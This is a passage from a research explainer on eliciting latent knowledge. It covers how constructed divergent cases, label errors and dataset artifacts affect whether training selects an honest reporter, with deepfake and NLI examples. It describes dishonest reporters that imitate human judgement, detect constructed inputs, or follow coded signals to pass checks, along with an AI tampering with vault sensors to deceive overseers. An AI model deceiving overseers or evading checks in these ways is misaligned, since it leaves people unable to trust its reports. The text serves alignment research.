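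- *u* is the share of all inputs that are divergent without anyone noticing, and whose labels also follow appearances.

Assume that the direct translator always gives the true answer, the human simulator always goes by appearances, and all other labels are correct. The direct translator then disagrees with the labels on the mislabeled planned cases and the unnoticed ones, a share of *dx* + *u*. The human simulator disagrees only on the planned cases with correct labels, a share of *d*(1 − *x*). The direct translator has the lower error if

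*dx* + *u* < *d*(1 − *x*), which simplifies to *u* < *d*(1 − 2*x*).

If 5 percent of inputs are planned divergent cases and 10 percent of those have the wrong label, *u* has to be below 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4 percent. Of 10,000 inputs, 500 would be planned cases, and 50 of those would be mislabeled.

| Unnoticed divergent cases | Direct translator's errors | Human simulator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 |
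| 100 (1 percent) | 150 | 450 |
| 400 (4 percent) | 450 | 450 |
| 600 (6 percent) | 650 | 450 |

If half or more of the planned cases have the wrong label, the direct translator cannot come out ahead, even with no unnoticed cases.

Random label errors do less harm than errors concentrated on unnoticed thefts. Suppose the builder labels all 500 planned cases correctly, but someone then reverses 500 of the 10,000 labels at random. The direct translator would be marked wrong on about 500 cases and the human simulator on about 950. If the 500 wrong labels were instead all on unnoticed thefts outside the planned cases, each reporter would be marked wrong on 500.

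The direct translator's lower error count does not guarantee that training will find it. A third reporter could recognize constructed inputs by their artifacts, answer truthfully on those, and answer according to appearances on all others. It would disagree with the labels only on the 50 mislabeled planned cases, so it would have fewer errors than the direct translator whenever there are unnoticed divergent cases.

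One of Alavi's experiments shows how much such errors can affect a trained network. The images showed birds on land or water, with a faint watermark that usually appeared with one kind of bird. Alavi randomized the backgrounds so that they no longer helped predict the label, but left the watermarks unchanged. A classifier trained on these images was 93.4 percent accurate on its worst group. Alavi then replaced the bird with one of the other kind in 5 percent of the training images and kept the old labels. Worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4 percent.

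The watermark usually still matched the old label, so a classifier that relied on it could fit the wrong labels, much as a human simulator fits labels that follow appearances. When Alavi randomized the watermarks as well, a 10 percent rate of bad swaps lowered worst-group accuracy only from 98.2 to 85.9 percent. In a simulated linear model, one bad edit among 1,000 otherwise correctly labeled examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fit it. Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting every example exactly, restored some tolerance for bad edits.

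To estimate *u*, the builder has to check inputs that seem ordinary, using a withheld sensor or other evidence that the trick would not affect. If a random sample of 300 of these inputs contains no hidden thefts, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate among them all is below about 1 percent.

### When another model supplies the label

Many builders use a language model to judge whether an edit worked or what the correct answer is after the edit. The label is then the model's judgment rather than a record of the truth, and a reporter can learn to copy the model's mistakes just as it can copy a person's.

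Wang and colleagues compared 15 models as judges of the edited texts. Judges agreed with people most reliably when they came from a different model family than the editor and had no extra training on the dataset. Judges with such training were generally better at classifying ordinary examples but often worse at judging edits. Even the best judges' estimates of the share of edits that worked differed from people's by an average of 22.8 percentage points. The published differences imply that most judges accepted too many of the movie review edits, which would put false labels into a training set.

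Part of the gap may come from the human side, because the participants agreed with each other only moderately and judged just 45 edits per dataset for each model and method. Newer models may also be better judges, but a builder can find out only by auditing them:

1. Take a random sample of accepted inputs for each type of edit, because one type may fail far more often than the others.
2. Mix in untouched originals, sham edits and deliberately spoiled edits to measure the judge's own errors.
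3. Have people label the sample with access to the hidden evidence but not to the intended label or the judge's answer.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the error rate as well as the rate in the sample.

Alavi's first automatic auditor, which was based on CLIP, wrongly flagged 2 to 14 percent of unedited images, so Alavi replaced it. The new auditor rarely flagged undamaged edits of birds and cars, but it caught only 43 to 56 percent of the edits that redrew the object. Some redrawn birds may still have been the right kind, so the auditor's true miss rate is unknown.

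The upper limit on the error rate matters because a small sample can miss errors. If an audit of 50 inputs finds none, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. When Alavi deliberately included bird swaps among the candidate edits, an audit of 50 found all of them bad, which ruled out that type of edit. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2 to 85.6 percent.

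For the vault, if an audit of 50 planned divergent cases found no errors, the upper bound on *x* would be 5.8 percent. With *d* at 5 percent, the direct translator would then have the lower error as long as *u* stayed below about 4.4 percent.

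## Finding construction artifacts and making them uninformative

Even with accurate labels, constructed inputs are of little use if a reporter can match the labels by detecting construction artifacts. Builders can rarely remove every artifact, but they can try to make the artifacts useless for predicting the answer.

### When a trace is harmless

A construction artifact is harmless for a given comparison only if it is equally common under both labels. This must hold overall and among inputs that match in every other cue, because two cues can together reveal an answer that neither reveals alone. These other cues exclude the evidence the reporter is supposed to use, such as the command log.

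Suppose a builder has 500 pictures for each of the four vault cases and edits only the divergent ones, pasting a glass copy onto 500 empty pedestals and an empty pedestal over 500 real diamonds. Half of the pictures with a safe diamond then contain an edit, and so do half of those without one, so an edit alone doesn't reveal whether the diamond is safe. But a reporter could detect the edits, reverse whatever the edited pictures suggest, and accept the rest. It would get all 2,000 right without any information about the diamond. The builder therefore has to check for artifacts separately in the pictures that show a diamond and those that show an empty pedestal.

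Real datasets also have cues that are stronger when combined. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (Astrid and Foteinopoulou, 2026) examines a collection of over a million real and manipulated videos. The manipulated files tended to be larger, but differences in video length partly hid this pattern. Dividing each file's size by its duration made the pattern much clearer.

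### Scoring a detector of edits

Astrid and Foteinopoulou measured the difference with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. This is the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray experiments, but on a scale from 0 to 1, so guessing gives 0.5. File size alone gave an AUROC of 0.70, and file size per second gave 0.91.

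Suppose a builder has 10,000 pictures that all seem to show a safe diamond. In 9,000 of them, the diamond is real and the picture is unedited. In the other 1,000, the builder has pasted in a glass copy. A program that can detect edits but can't tell a real diamond from a glass copy gives every edited picture a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. Every unsafe picture scores higher than every safe one, so the program's AUROC for "unsafe" is 1.0.

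The builder then makes sham edits to 1,000 of the safe pictures, cutting out the real diamond and pasting it back. A randomly chosen safe picture is still unedited eight times out of nine, and the unsafe picture then gets the higher score. One time in nine, both pictures are edited and their scores are equal. The AUROC is 8/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 17/18, or about 0.94.

| Safe pictures with a sham edit | Share of safe pictures with the trace | AUROC of the edit detector |
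|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 11 percent | 0.94 |
| 4,500 | 50 percent | 0.75 |
| 9,000 | 100 percent | 0.5 |

Adding 1,000 sham edits does not meet the condition, even though it makes the edited pictures half safe and half unsafe. The trace is in 100 percent of the unsafe pictures but only 11 percent of the safe ones, so an unedited picture is still certain to be safe.

A builder who can't make 9,000 sham edits could drop the 8,000 unedited pictures and compare only the 1,000 real edits with the 1,000 sham ones. The edit detector would again score 0.5, but the set would be smaller and less varied.

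### Giving a model the part that should not suffice

In a partial-input test, a model sees only part of each input, and that part should not be enough to answer the question. If the model still does better than guessing, the part it sees contains information about the answer.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether a hypothesis alone reveals its label in two large inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. It shouldn't, because whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise. The datasets' builders had shown workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, and these instructions determined the labels.

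A simple word-counting classifier given only the hypotheses labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI examples correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3 percent. On the two parts of MultiNLI, the classifier scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, against a baseline of about 35. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had used shortcuts. To make a hypothesis false, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "no," or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To make one that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, so these hypotheses tended to be longer.

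Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples by whether this classifier had got them right. The best model they tested that also saw the premises scored 93.4 percent on the SNLI examples the classifier got right and 72.7 percent on the rest. The model probably relied on some of the same shortcuts, although the second group may also contain harder problems.

Replacing the workers with language models does not solve this problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on machine-written inference data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar artifacts.

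A detector can identify fake speech from a single number that should not be enough. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset of genuine and fake speech. The genuine recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end, probably because developers of speech synthesizers usually trim silence from their training data. A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

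Full detectors seem to have used the silence too. RawNet2, an established detector, had an error rate of 3.6 percent after training on full recordings and 15.5 percent after training on trimmed ones. The error rate of another network, trained on full recordings, rose from 7.4 to 35.3 percent when the researchers trimmed only the test recordings. But trimming also removes the faint background noise within the silence, which a synthesizer may reproduce badly and which is legitimate evidence of a fake, so these increases can't be attributed entirely to the length of the silence. The result from the network that received only the length is clearer evidence of an artifact.

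Later work found the same weakness. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the 2021 ASVspoof challenge included hidden test sets without silence, and the top-ranked systems did worse on them. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that detectors retrained without silence still struggled with unfamiliar kinds of fake speech, so the original scores made the problem seem easier than it was.

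The pattern can reverse in another dataset. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that in FakeAVCeleb, a set of real and manipulated videos, those with fake audio start with a short silence that the real ones lack. A detector that had learned from ASVspoof to treat an opening silence as a sign of genuine speech would tend to misclassify these videos.

A good score on part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that a model with the full input uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point in a study of models that look for the mistake in an agent's transcript. To test whether a model uses a cue, the study moves only that cue within a transcript and leaves the mistake where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

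A poor score does not show that the data are free of artifacts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples from inference data in which the premise says a child is smiling at a camera and the hypothesis says the child is crying. A model could learn to predict a contradiction when "camera" is in the premise and "crying" is in the hypothesis, without learning anything about smiling. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't find this pattern because half of it is in the premise.

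The builder could give a classifier only the area around the pedestal in each of the 10,000 pictures, with the object covered by a mask of fixed size. An AUROC well above 0.5 would mean the surroundings reveal the label, perhaps through blending or a missing shadow.

### Telling constructed inputs from natural ones

A builder can also train a classifier to separate constructed inputs from natural ones and test it on inputs it hasn't seen. The builder doesn't need to know beforehand where the traces are. The BERT classifier that recognized revised movie reviews is one example.

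A high score means that the construction process leaves a trace, but the trace may not predict the label, as with those reviews. If the builder has used sham edits, it is more useful to train the classifier to tell real edits from sham ones, again withholding the evidence that should decide the answer. If the classifier succeeds, the sham edits don't leave the same traces as the real ones.

A score near 0.5 is evidence only that classifiers of similar strength, trained on a similar amount of data, would struggle to find artifacts. A small network might miss a pattern in the compression that a large predictor represents clearly. The classifier should therefore be at least as capable as the reporter, and if the reporter reads a predictor's internal state, the classifier should read it too.

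Small imbalances become easier to detect as a dataset grows. *Competency Problems* (2021) proves a version of this for language data. It shows that if the people who write or select the examples have any bias, the chance of a statistically significant link between some feature and the label rises with dataset size. An imbalance that does no harm in a pilot with 200 inputs may be usable by a model trained on 200,000.

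### Changing the process and nothing else

Sham edits can test whether a trained model relies on a trace. The builder runs the model on an input before and after a sham edit, and any change in the model's answer must come from the editing process.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images. The dataset's real photographs are JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail to save space, while its generated images are PNG files, a format that keeps it. The researchers first compressed the generated images as JPEGs, and detectors began to classify them as real. This was inconclusive because compression might also have destroyed genuine signs of generation.

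One detector correctly classified 80.5 percent of a set of real face photographs that had been stored as PNGs. It classified 94.8 percent correctly after the photographs were lightly compressed and 100 percent after they were heavily compressed. These photographs contained no signs of generation for compression to destroy, so the detector must have been treating compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

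Image size was also a cue, because each generator produced images of one fixed size while the photographs varied in size. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they were trained on.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found a similar problem with generative inpainting, which redraws one region of a picture. Many inpainting programs compress the whole picture with a network called an autoencoder, redraw the region in compressed form, and then rebuild the whole picture. Rebuilding slightly changes the fine detail everywhere, even outside that region.

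The researchers separated the effect of the redrawn region from that of the rebuilt background. The table shows how often one strong detector called each kind of picture fake.

| Picture | Generated object | Rebuilt background | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | No | No | 1 percent |
| Photograph that went through the autoencoder only | No | Yes | 91 percent |
| Edited picture with the original object put back | No | Yes | 88 percent |
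| Ordinary edited picture | Yes | Yes | 89 percent |
| Edited picture with the original background put back | Yes | No | 11 percent |

Passing a photograph through the autoencoder alone is in effect a sham edit, and the detector labeled the result fake about as often as it did a real edit. Restoring the original background while keeping all the generated content made most of the edits undetectable. The same change reduced the accuracy of two commercial detection services from over 91 percent to about 55 percent.

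If a vault builder used such a program only on the unsafe pictures, the entire background would reveal the label. Restoring the original pixels outside the repainted area would remove that trace, but not the traces inside it. When Nebioglu and colleagues trained new detectors on pictures with restored backgrounds, the best was right 75.3 percent of the time.

Passing a sham-edit test shows only that a model ignores the traces the sham edit leaves. A real diamond pasted back into its own outline fits perfectly, while a glass copy from another photograph may not. Pasting in the same diamond from a photograph taken on another day would match the glass edit more closely. For generated edits, the sham should redraw the object as well as rebuild the picture.

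### Holding back a construction method

The last test is to leave one construction method out of training and use it only for testing. For example, a reporter trained on pasted pictures could be tested on pictures from a generative editor. If its accuracy drops, it may have depended on traces of pasting, or the new cases may be harder. Comparing each set with sham edits made by the same method would help separate these explanations.

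Good performance on the new method can come from an artifact that both methods share. Astrid and Foteinopoulou trained a simple statistical classifier on the size and duration of files in the large video collection, then tested it on FakeAVCeleb. Its AUROC was 0.85, about the same as that of a classifier trained on FakeAVCeleb itself (0.86). Neither classifier received any picture or sound.

File size alone scored 0.50 on a third dataset, DFDC, so the pattern is not a general property of manipulated video. Astrid and Foteinopoulou don't know what causes it. They also leave open whether it is present in the pictures and sound that a detector normally receives.

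GenImage had a similar problem. Detectors trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion did very well on images from Wukong, another generator that produces images of the same size. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the size difference between real and generated training images, accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points. Part of the detectors' apparent success on a new generator had come from recognizing image size.

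The held-out method should therefore differ from the others in as many steps as possible, including the software that saves the file. In the inpainting study, even detectors trained on a mixture of ordinary edits and edits with restored backgrounds were less accurate on background-restored pictures when the inpainting program was unfamiliar (58.6 percent) than when it was familiar (69.4 percent).

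### Why realism is not enough

Making edits more realistic may not solve the problem of artifacts, because realism usually means that people can't see the edit, while the condition concerns what a model can detect. In the inpainting study, 153 people recognized ordinary edits 63.8 percent of the time, while the best detectors classified over 97 percent of real and edited pictures correctly. With the original backgrounds restored, people recognized the edits 56.2 percent of the time.

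A faint trace can also be as informative as an obvious one. If it occurs in every unsafe picture and no safe one, it predicts the label perfectly. Better editing makes the trace harder to learn but doesn't weaken its link with the label.

Some traces, such as watermarks, are added on purpose. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an invisible watermark that an encoder adds to a finished picture and a matching decoder can read. OpenAI includes this watermark, along with metadata about origin, in images from ChatGPT and its other tools, and notes that watermarks can survive changes such as screenshots. Chawake (2026), in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*, reports that Apple's phone software now adds the SynthID watermark to some AI-edited photos.

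Such marks will become more common because European Union law requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated or manipulated content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Systems that reach the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from the start, and older systems have until 2 December. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* mentions an exception for tools that only assist with editing.

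A builder who makes every glass copy with a commercial image editor may put an invisible mark on every unsafe picture, which would reveal the label. Running the safe pictures through the same editor fixes this only if the editor marks them too. A builder could check a sample from each label with OpenAI's public tool, which checks files for OpenAI's own marks.

Removing the watermark may not be enough to hide that an image is generated. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), Google's Gemini still identified all of its own generated test images as artificial after the researchers removed the visible logo and neutralized the hidden watermark. The images had other signs that Gemini could use.

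Realism is still worth some effort, because a divergent case has to mislead the people who look at it. But a model that can detect more than they can could infer the label from artifacts they miss.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in what they do to the link between the trace and the label.

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sham edits throughout | One extra edit for every untouched input | Leaves it in place but makes it equally common under both labels |
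| Varied construction methods | Building and checking several pipelines | Replaces one reliable trace with several less reliable ones |
| Better realism | Skilled work or better software for each kind of edit | Makes it fainter |
| Training against an artifact detector | A second model and more difficult training | Discourages the reporter from using it |

The case for sham edits is strongest because they address the condition directly. Making 9,000 of them would cost $5,850 at the 65 cents that Kaushik and colleagues paid for each revised review, or about $24 at the price of the automatic pipeline that rewrote reference passages.

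The best evidence comes from Grommelt and colleagues, who gave real and generated training images the same compression and similar sizes. Accuracy across the eight generators in GenImage then rose from 71.7 to 82.7 percent for one kind of detector and from 74.1 to 85.8 percent for another, although the new training sets were less than a quarter of the original size.

Real and generated images have to go through exactly the same processing. Compressing every image at random does not achieve this, because photographs that were already JPEGs are compressed twice and generated images only once. Grommelt and colleagues point out that the second compression leaves its own marks.

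Matching the content of the images is not enough either. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) pairs real photographs with generated versions of the same scenes, so that the subject doesn't reveal which is which. The resulting detector's accuracy still fell from 97.4 to 81.1 percent when Nebioglu and colleagues restored the backgrounds, and to 56 percent on pictures where the edit covered at most a fifth of the area. The real photographs had not gone through a generator, so the generator's traces still predicted the label.

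*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing too little leaves misleading correlations and balancing too much removes meaningful information. For example, if the builder made the command logs equally likely to record a theft under both labels, the reporter would have nothing left to learn from.

Deleting inputs that contain a telltale artifact takes less work than balancing, but it can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains the word "no." The word would then appear mostly in hypotheses with the other two labels, and a model could use it to rule out contradiction.

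Varying the construction method works best together with sham edits. Varied blending helped the product detectors, but if a builder applies five editors only to unsafe pictures, a large network can learn the traces of all five. Each editor should produce equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures. The same goes for transcripts, where resampling a sentence without changing its meaning can serve as the sham edit.

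Training against an artifact detector is useful when nobody can rebuild an existing dataset. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) describes one such method for language inference. A small classifier tries to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis alone. Training improves the classifier while also changing the representation to make the label harder for it to predict. This pushes the full model towards comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

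This would backfire on the original 10,000 pictures if the second model's task were to detect edits. Every unsafe picture contains an edit and no safe one does, so making the reporter's representation useless for detecting edits would also make it useless for detecting unsafe pictures. The builder would have to add sham edits first, or give the second model only the part of the picture that shouldn't reveal the answer.

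Evidence for such training methods is also weaker. *HypoNLI* (2020) explores them because collecting cleaner data takes more time and money. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a related method gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model can answer. Without this method, accuracy on SNLI was only 0.2 points lower. SNLI accuracy is a poor measure of whether the method worked, because the test examples contain the same artifacts as the training examples, and a model that ignored the artifacts could score lower. A test set with balanced artifacts would be more informative.

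The builder can sometimes keep the traces out of the model's input. In the design for the simulated vault, the predictor never receives the footage that shows the glass copy or the photograph. The command log is then the main place to look for artifacts, and the builder should check that the timing and formatting of commands don't differ between thefts and harmless movements.

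## Whether constructed cases can select an honest reporter

If a builder has correctly labeled divergent cases, has balanced the construction artifacts, and has checked that the predictor can infer the latent fact, training on these cases should favor the direct translator. The human simulator gets them all wrong, so any training method that reduces errors will move away from it.

This rules out only dishonest reporters that say what an observer would conclude. Christiano and colleagues look for other kinds by playing a game in which one side proposes a way to train the reporter and the other describes a situation where that training would produce a bad one. The situation only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely, and a single convincing one defeats the proposal. They tried three ways of getting better labels and found a bad reporter that each could still produce.

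### A person who stages the tampering

In the simplest proposal, the trusted operator described earlier exploits a vulnerability in the camera's software, fools a colleague, and labels the case. A reporter that imitates the colleague gets the label wrong.

A more thorough reporter could search the actions for signs of every vulnerability a person might think of, find the one the operator used, and correctly report tampering. It would use only concepts that people already have, but use them better than the colleague did. A complete search would often take too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that searches as well as it can.

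A staged case could expose this reporter only if the reporter missed a trick that the direct translator reported, and the direct translator can report a trick only if the predictor has identified it. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor can identify a trick that a person thought of, a good enough search through human ideas can find it too. If the predictor misses the trick, both reporters fail. Either way, staged cases don't favor the direct translator.

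The two reporters give different answers once a more capable AI operates the vault. Suppose the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting an effect in transistors that no human knows about. The predictor accounts for the effect, so the direct translator reports tampering. The thorough reporter finds nothing that a person would recognize as tampering and says the diamond is safe. No human operator could have staged this trick on purpose, so the training data could not have included it.

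The same limit applies to pasted images, edited transcripts and simulated thefts. The label of a constructed case records something the builder understood, so a reporter can match the label by working out what the builder would have written down. Even a simulator's random changes follow rules that people wrote.

### Giving the operator AI assistance

AI assistants could help the operator understand more by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. The operator could then stage tricks that nobody could have devised alone. To keep the assistants honest, developers could train them only on tasks that break down into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works, because they think the proposal fails anyway.

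A reporter limited to what people understood before would get some of the new cases wrong. But a reporter that reasons with everything people and their assistants now understand would match all the labels. It would still miss tampering that depends on something only the predictor has learned.

There may always be something of this kind. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, whether or not anyone can explain the result. People learn by considering arguments and testing hypotheses, and some knowledge may take far more computation to acquire that way than by gradient descent. For example, training a stronger version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation than training one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

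The difference in cost matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training the predictor. If developers could spend any amount, the assistants might eventually catch up.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a similar objection to training on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators. A reporter trained on labels from evaluators 1 to 10 might learn to imitate a hypothetical evaluator 15, who is more careful but can still be fooled, instead of extrapolating to the truth.

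### Adopting the best available model

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than people, perhaps people could use it to improve their picture of the world. Under a proposal called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to that picture which would let people make the best predictions. The operator then uses the improved picture to run the vault and label the results. If the search works as well as ordinary training, the predictor no longer has an advantage over the operator.

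However, the model that predicts best may not represent familiar objects such as diamonds and robbers. It might instead use quantities that correspond to nothing people recognize. It could predict every pixel of the video and still leave the operator unable to tell whether the diamond is in the room. The search might also find a model that uses the word "diamond" with a different meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

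Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine aliens giving us the code for a simulation of our universe and enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves. Discovering the code might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar things might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. However, they don't explain how people would recognize the right match in any model they were given. Without such an explanation, people would still not know how to question an accurate predictor.

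They conclude that better data is not enough in the worst case, and that the training method itself must also favor the direct translator.

### Problems the predictor has already solved

One way to favor the direct translator is to penalize reporters for the computation they use. The human simulator has to infer a conclusion from the video and actions, while the direct translator can look up one the predictor has already computed.

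This doesn't help if the reasoning is easy, because translating from a very large predictor might mean reading many of its variables, which could take more computation than simulating a person. The builder would therefore need cases where the answer takes a lot of computation to work out from the evidence, but the predictor has already computed it in making its predictions.

Suppose the vault contains 50 identical boxes, one of which holds the diamond. The robot arm swaps boxes thousands of times behind the shutter, and later it may open any of them in front of the camera. The predictor has to track the diamond to predict that footage. A reporter could look up the diamond's position in the predictor's state or retrace every swap from the command log.

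The problem can't be too hard either. If an operator encrypts a message and shows only the encrypted text, the predictor can't recover the message, so the direct translator can't report it.

Even well-chosen cases may not select a fully honest reporter. Suppose simulating a person takes 1 million operations on an ordinary case and 100 million on a hard one, while direct translation always takes 5 million. The last column assumes that 10 percent of cases are hard.

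| Reporter | Ordinary case | Hard case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1 million | 100 million | 10.9 million |
| Direct translator | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Simulates on ordinary cases, translates on hard ones | 1 million | 5 million | 1.4 million |

The direct translator uses less computation on average than the human simulator once about 4 percent of the cases are hard. But a reporter that switches between the two methods uses less than either, as long as it can recognize hard cases with little computation. It would answer honestly about the boxes but miss a theft that seemed easy to judge.

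Christiano and colleagues would still count this as progress, because such a reporter contains a direct translator that developers might be able to separate from the shortcuts. They find this approach more hopeful than their attempts to fix the labels, and they can't rule out that a clever dataset would work. But they have no general method for constructing the cases.

Constructed cases could also form a series. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber takes 1 second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, while the human simulator abruptly switches to answering that the diamond is there.

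Training could penalize sudden changes like this whenever the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" barely changes its state even though the new sentence describes a very different world. The builder of a simulated series could measure the change in the simulator instead, but that would work only for tricks that people know how to simulate.

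### Sensors that do not exist

Maxwell intended the spliced microphone recording to train a predictor to report what an intact sensor would have recorded. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists a $2,000 award to Maxwell among those for early ideas. In the online discussion and a later post, Christiano raised several objections to asking about hypothetical sensors.

The predictor may have evidence that the sensor doesn't exist. Ordinary training data contains readings only from installed sensors. If the predictor is given a description of a sensor that was never installed, it might treat the description as a sign that something strange has happened to the dataset, and predict accordingly.

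The right answer might also fail to reveal the tampering. If the sensor had existed, the AI might have found it and tampered with it too, so the correct prediction could be a false reading. In an extreme case, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with convincing copies. If someone broke an egg, the machines could make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk.

Christiano also argued that a reporter trained on invented readings might learn to predict whatever process generated them. For example, Maxwell suggested describing an imaginary detector that beeps when microscopic robots come within 10 feet, bringing such robots near it, and writing the beeps into the data. Whoever writes the beeps has to know that the robots are there. Christiano therefore compared the idea to having an operator stage the tampering, and the same kind of bad reporter could match the data.

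Maxwell replied that if a predictor failed on a missing sensor, the failure would probably be obvious, perhaps static, whereas a human simulator's mistakes are hard to notice. This is reassuring only if the output really is static, because a believable recording of a quiet room would be much more dangerous.

Maxwell also proposed training the predictor to ignore a sensor's absence. A camera films all around a vault that has no microphone. Someone then installs a microphone and records sound while the camera films the same view again. The predictor has to produce this sound from the first film, so predicting nothing because the microphone is missing raises its loss. This addresses the objection about existence, at least for sensors like those in the data. But the predictor could learn that the sound comes from a second take, and it would then again be predicting how someone made the data.

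Another suggestion was to replace the question about a camera with a thought experiment: if light passed through a pinhole at one location and fell on a plane at another, what image file would result? This question makes sense even if no camera exists. But the training answers still have to come from real cameras or someone's calculations, so the objection about predicting the process still applies.

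### Recognizing doctored data

A model could fit the data by recognizing which recordings were altered. To prevent this, Maxwell suggested training a classifier to tell altered recordings from untouched ones, and improving the alterations until the classifier can't easily detect them. This could remove crude splices, but the predictor may still notice traces that the classifier misses.

Better fakes make a constructed case harder to recognize, but even perfect ones would not solve the larger problem, which is that the reporter can imitate the person who constructed the case. Suppose an operator really does swap the diamond for a glass copy, and nobody edits the footage. A classifier has nothing to find, yet a reporter can still match the label by working out what the operator knew.

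Maxwell had other suggestions:

- Make real inputs look doctored when the system is in use. This would help against a reporter that answers truthfully only when it detects editing. But such a reporter might still notice that the actions are too sophisticated for a human operator.
- Remove knowledge of doctoring from the model. Christiano doubted that developers could remove knowledge of whole kinds of sensors from a capable model, because it could infer from the rest of its knowledge that microphones are possible. It could probably infer that people edit recordings, too.
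- Give the model problems that it can solve only by reasoning about doctoring, record its internal activity, and train a classifier to recognize this reasoning elsewhere. This assumes that the reasoning looks similar in new situations, which Maxwell did not test.

Together, these measures could make recognition less useful to a dishonest reporter. They don't guarantee that the reporter left after training is honest.

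### Constructing the case inside the predictor

As *ELK Thought Dump* points out, developers don't have the physical truth to train a reporter on. Constructed cases provide it only for situations that someone can create. A proposal by Abram Demski, which won a prize from the Alignment Research Center, avoids this limit by changing the predictor's internal state instead of the vault:

1. Start with an input for which the reporter says that the diamond is in the room.
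2. Choose a different answer, such as "no."
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
4. Recalculate everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part.
5. Ask the reporter other questions and have a person judge whether the answers are plausible together.

With a direct translator, the smallest change should be to whatever represents the diamond's position. The predicted consequences would change too, so the pressure plate's reading might fall from 67 millivolts to 7. With a human simulator, the answer depends on the video, so changing only the predicted video might be enough. The plate would still read 67, and the person would notice that this doesn't fit a missing diamond.

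The person knows what is supposed to be true because they specified it. They don't have to stage the theft or understand how it could happen, so this method might produce cases beyond any human operator's ability.

The Alignment Research Center gives two counterexamples. The first is a reporter whose answers don't depend on any fixed part of the predictor. For example, the predictor might list facts in the order it discovers them, so the diamond's position is recorded in a different place in the list each time. It is then unclear what the smallest sensible change would be.

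The second is a reporter that treats one part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. When someone changes the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone," and answers as a person would who saw the same footage but accepted that supposition. Writing the code takes a smaller change than altering the diamond's position and everything that goes with it, so the search in step 3 selects the code. The reporter's answers then pass every check in step 5.

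The signal plays the same role as a construction artifact, but it is inside the predictor. Random noise might erase it. However, the reporter could spread the code over many parts of the state, and the noise could also disturb the information that a direct translator needs.

### No guarantee, but possibly useful

These counterexamples show that training on constructed cases could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because a method that depends on people being able to outsmart an AI might stop working, with little warning, soon after AI systems surpass them. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

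Christiano and colleagues say they would still use tricky data if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different data and training methods, and treat an action as dangerous if any reporter detected tampering. Some reporters would learn from a small amount of very carefully checked data. Others would get inputs that are as hard as possible for a bad reporter but easy for someone who knows what happened. The researchers would also keep some of the data from the predictor, so that it had less information about what the evaluators could detect.

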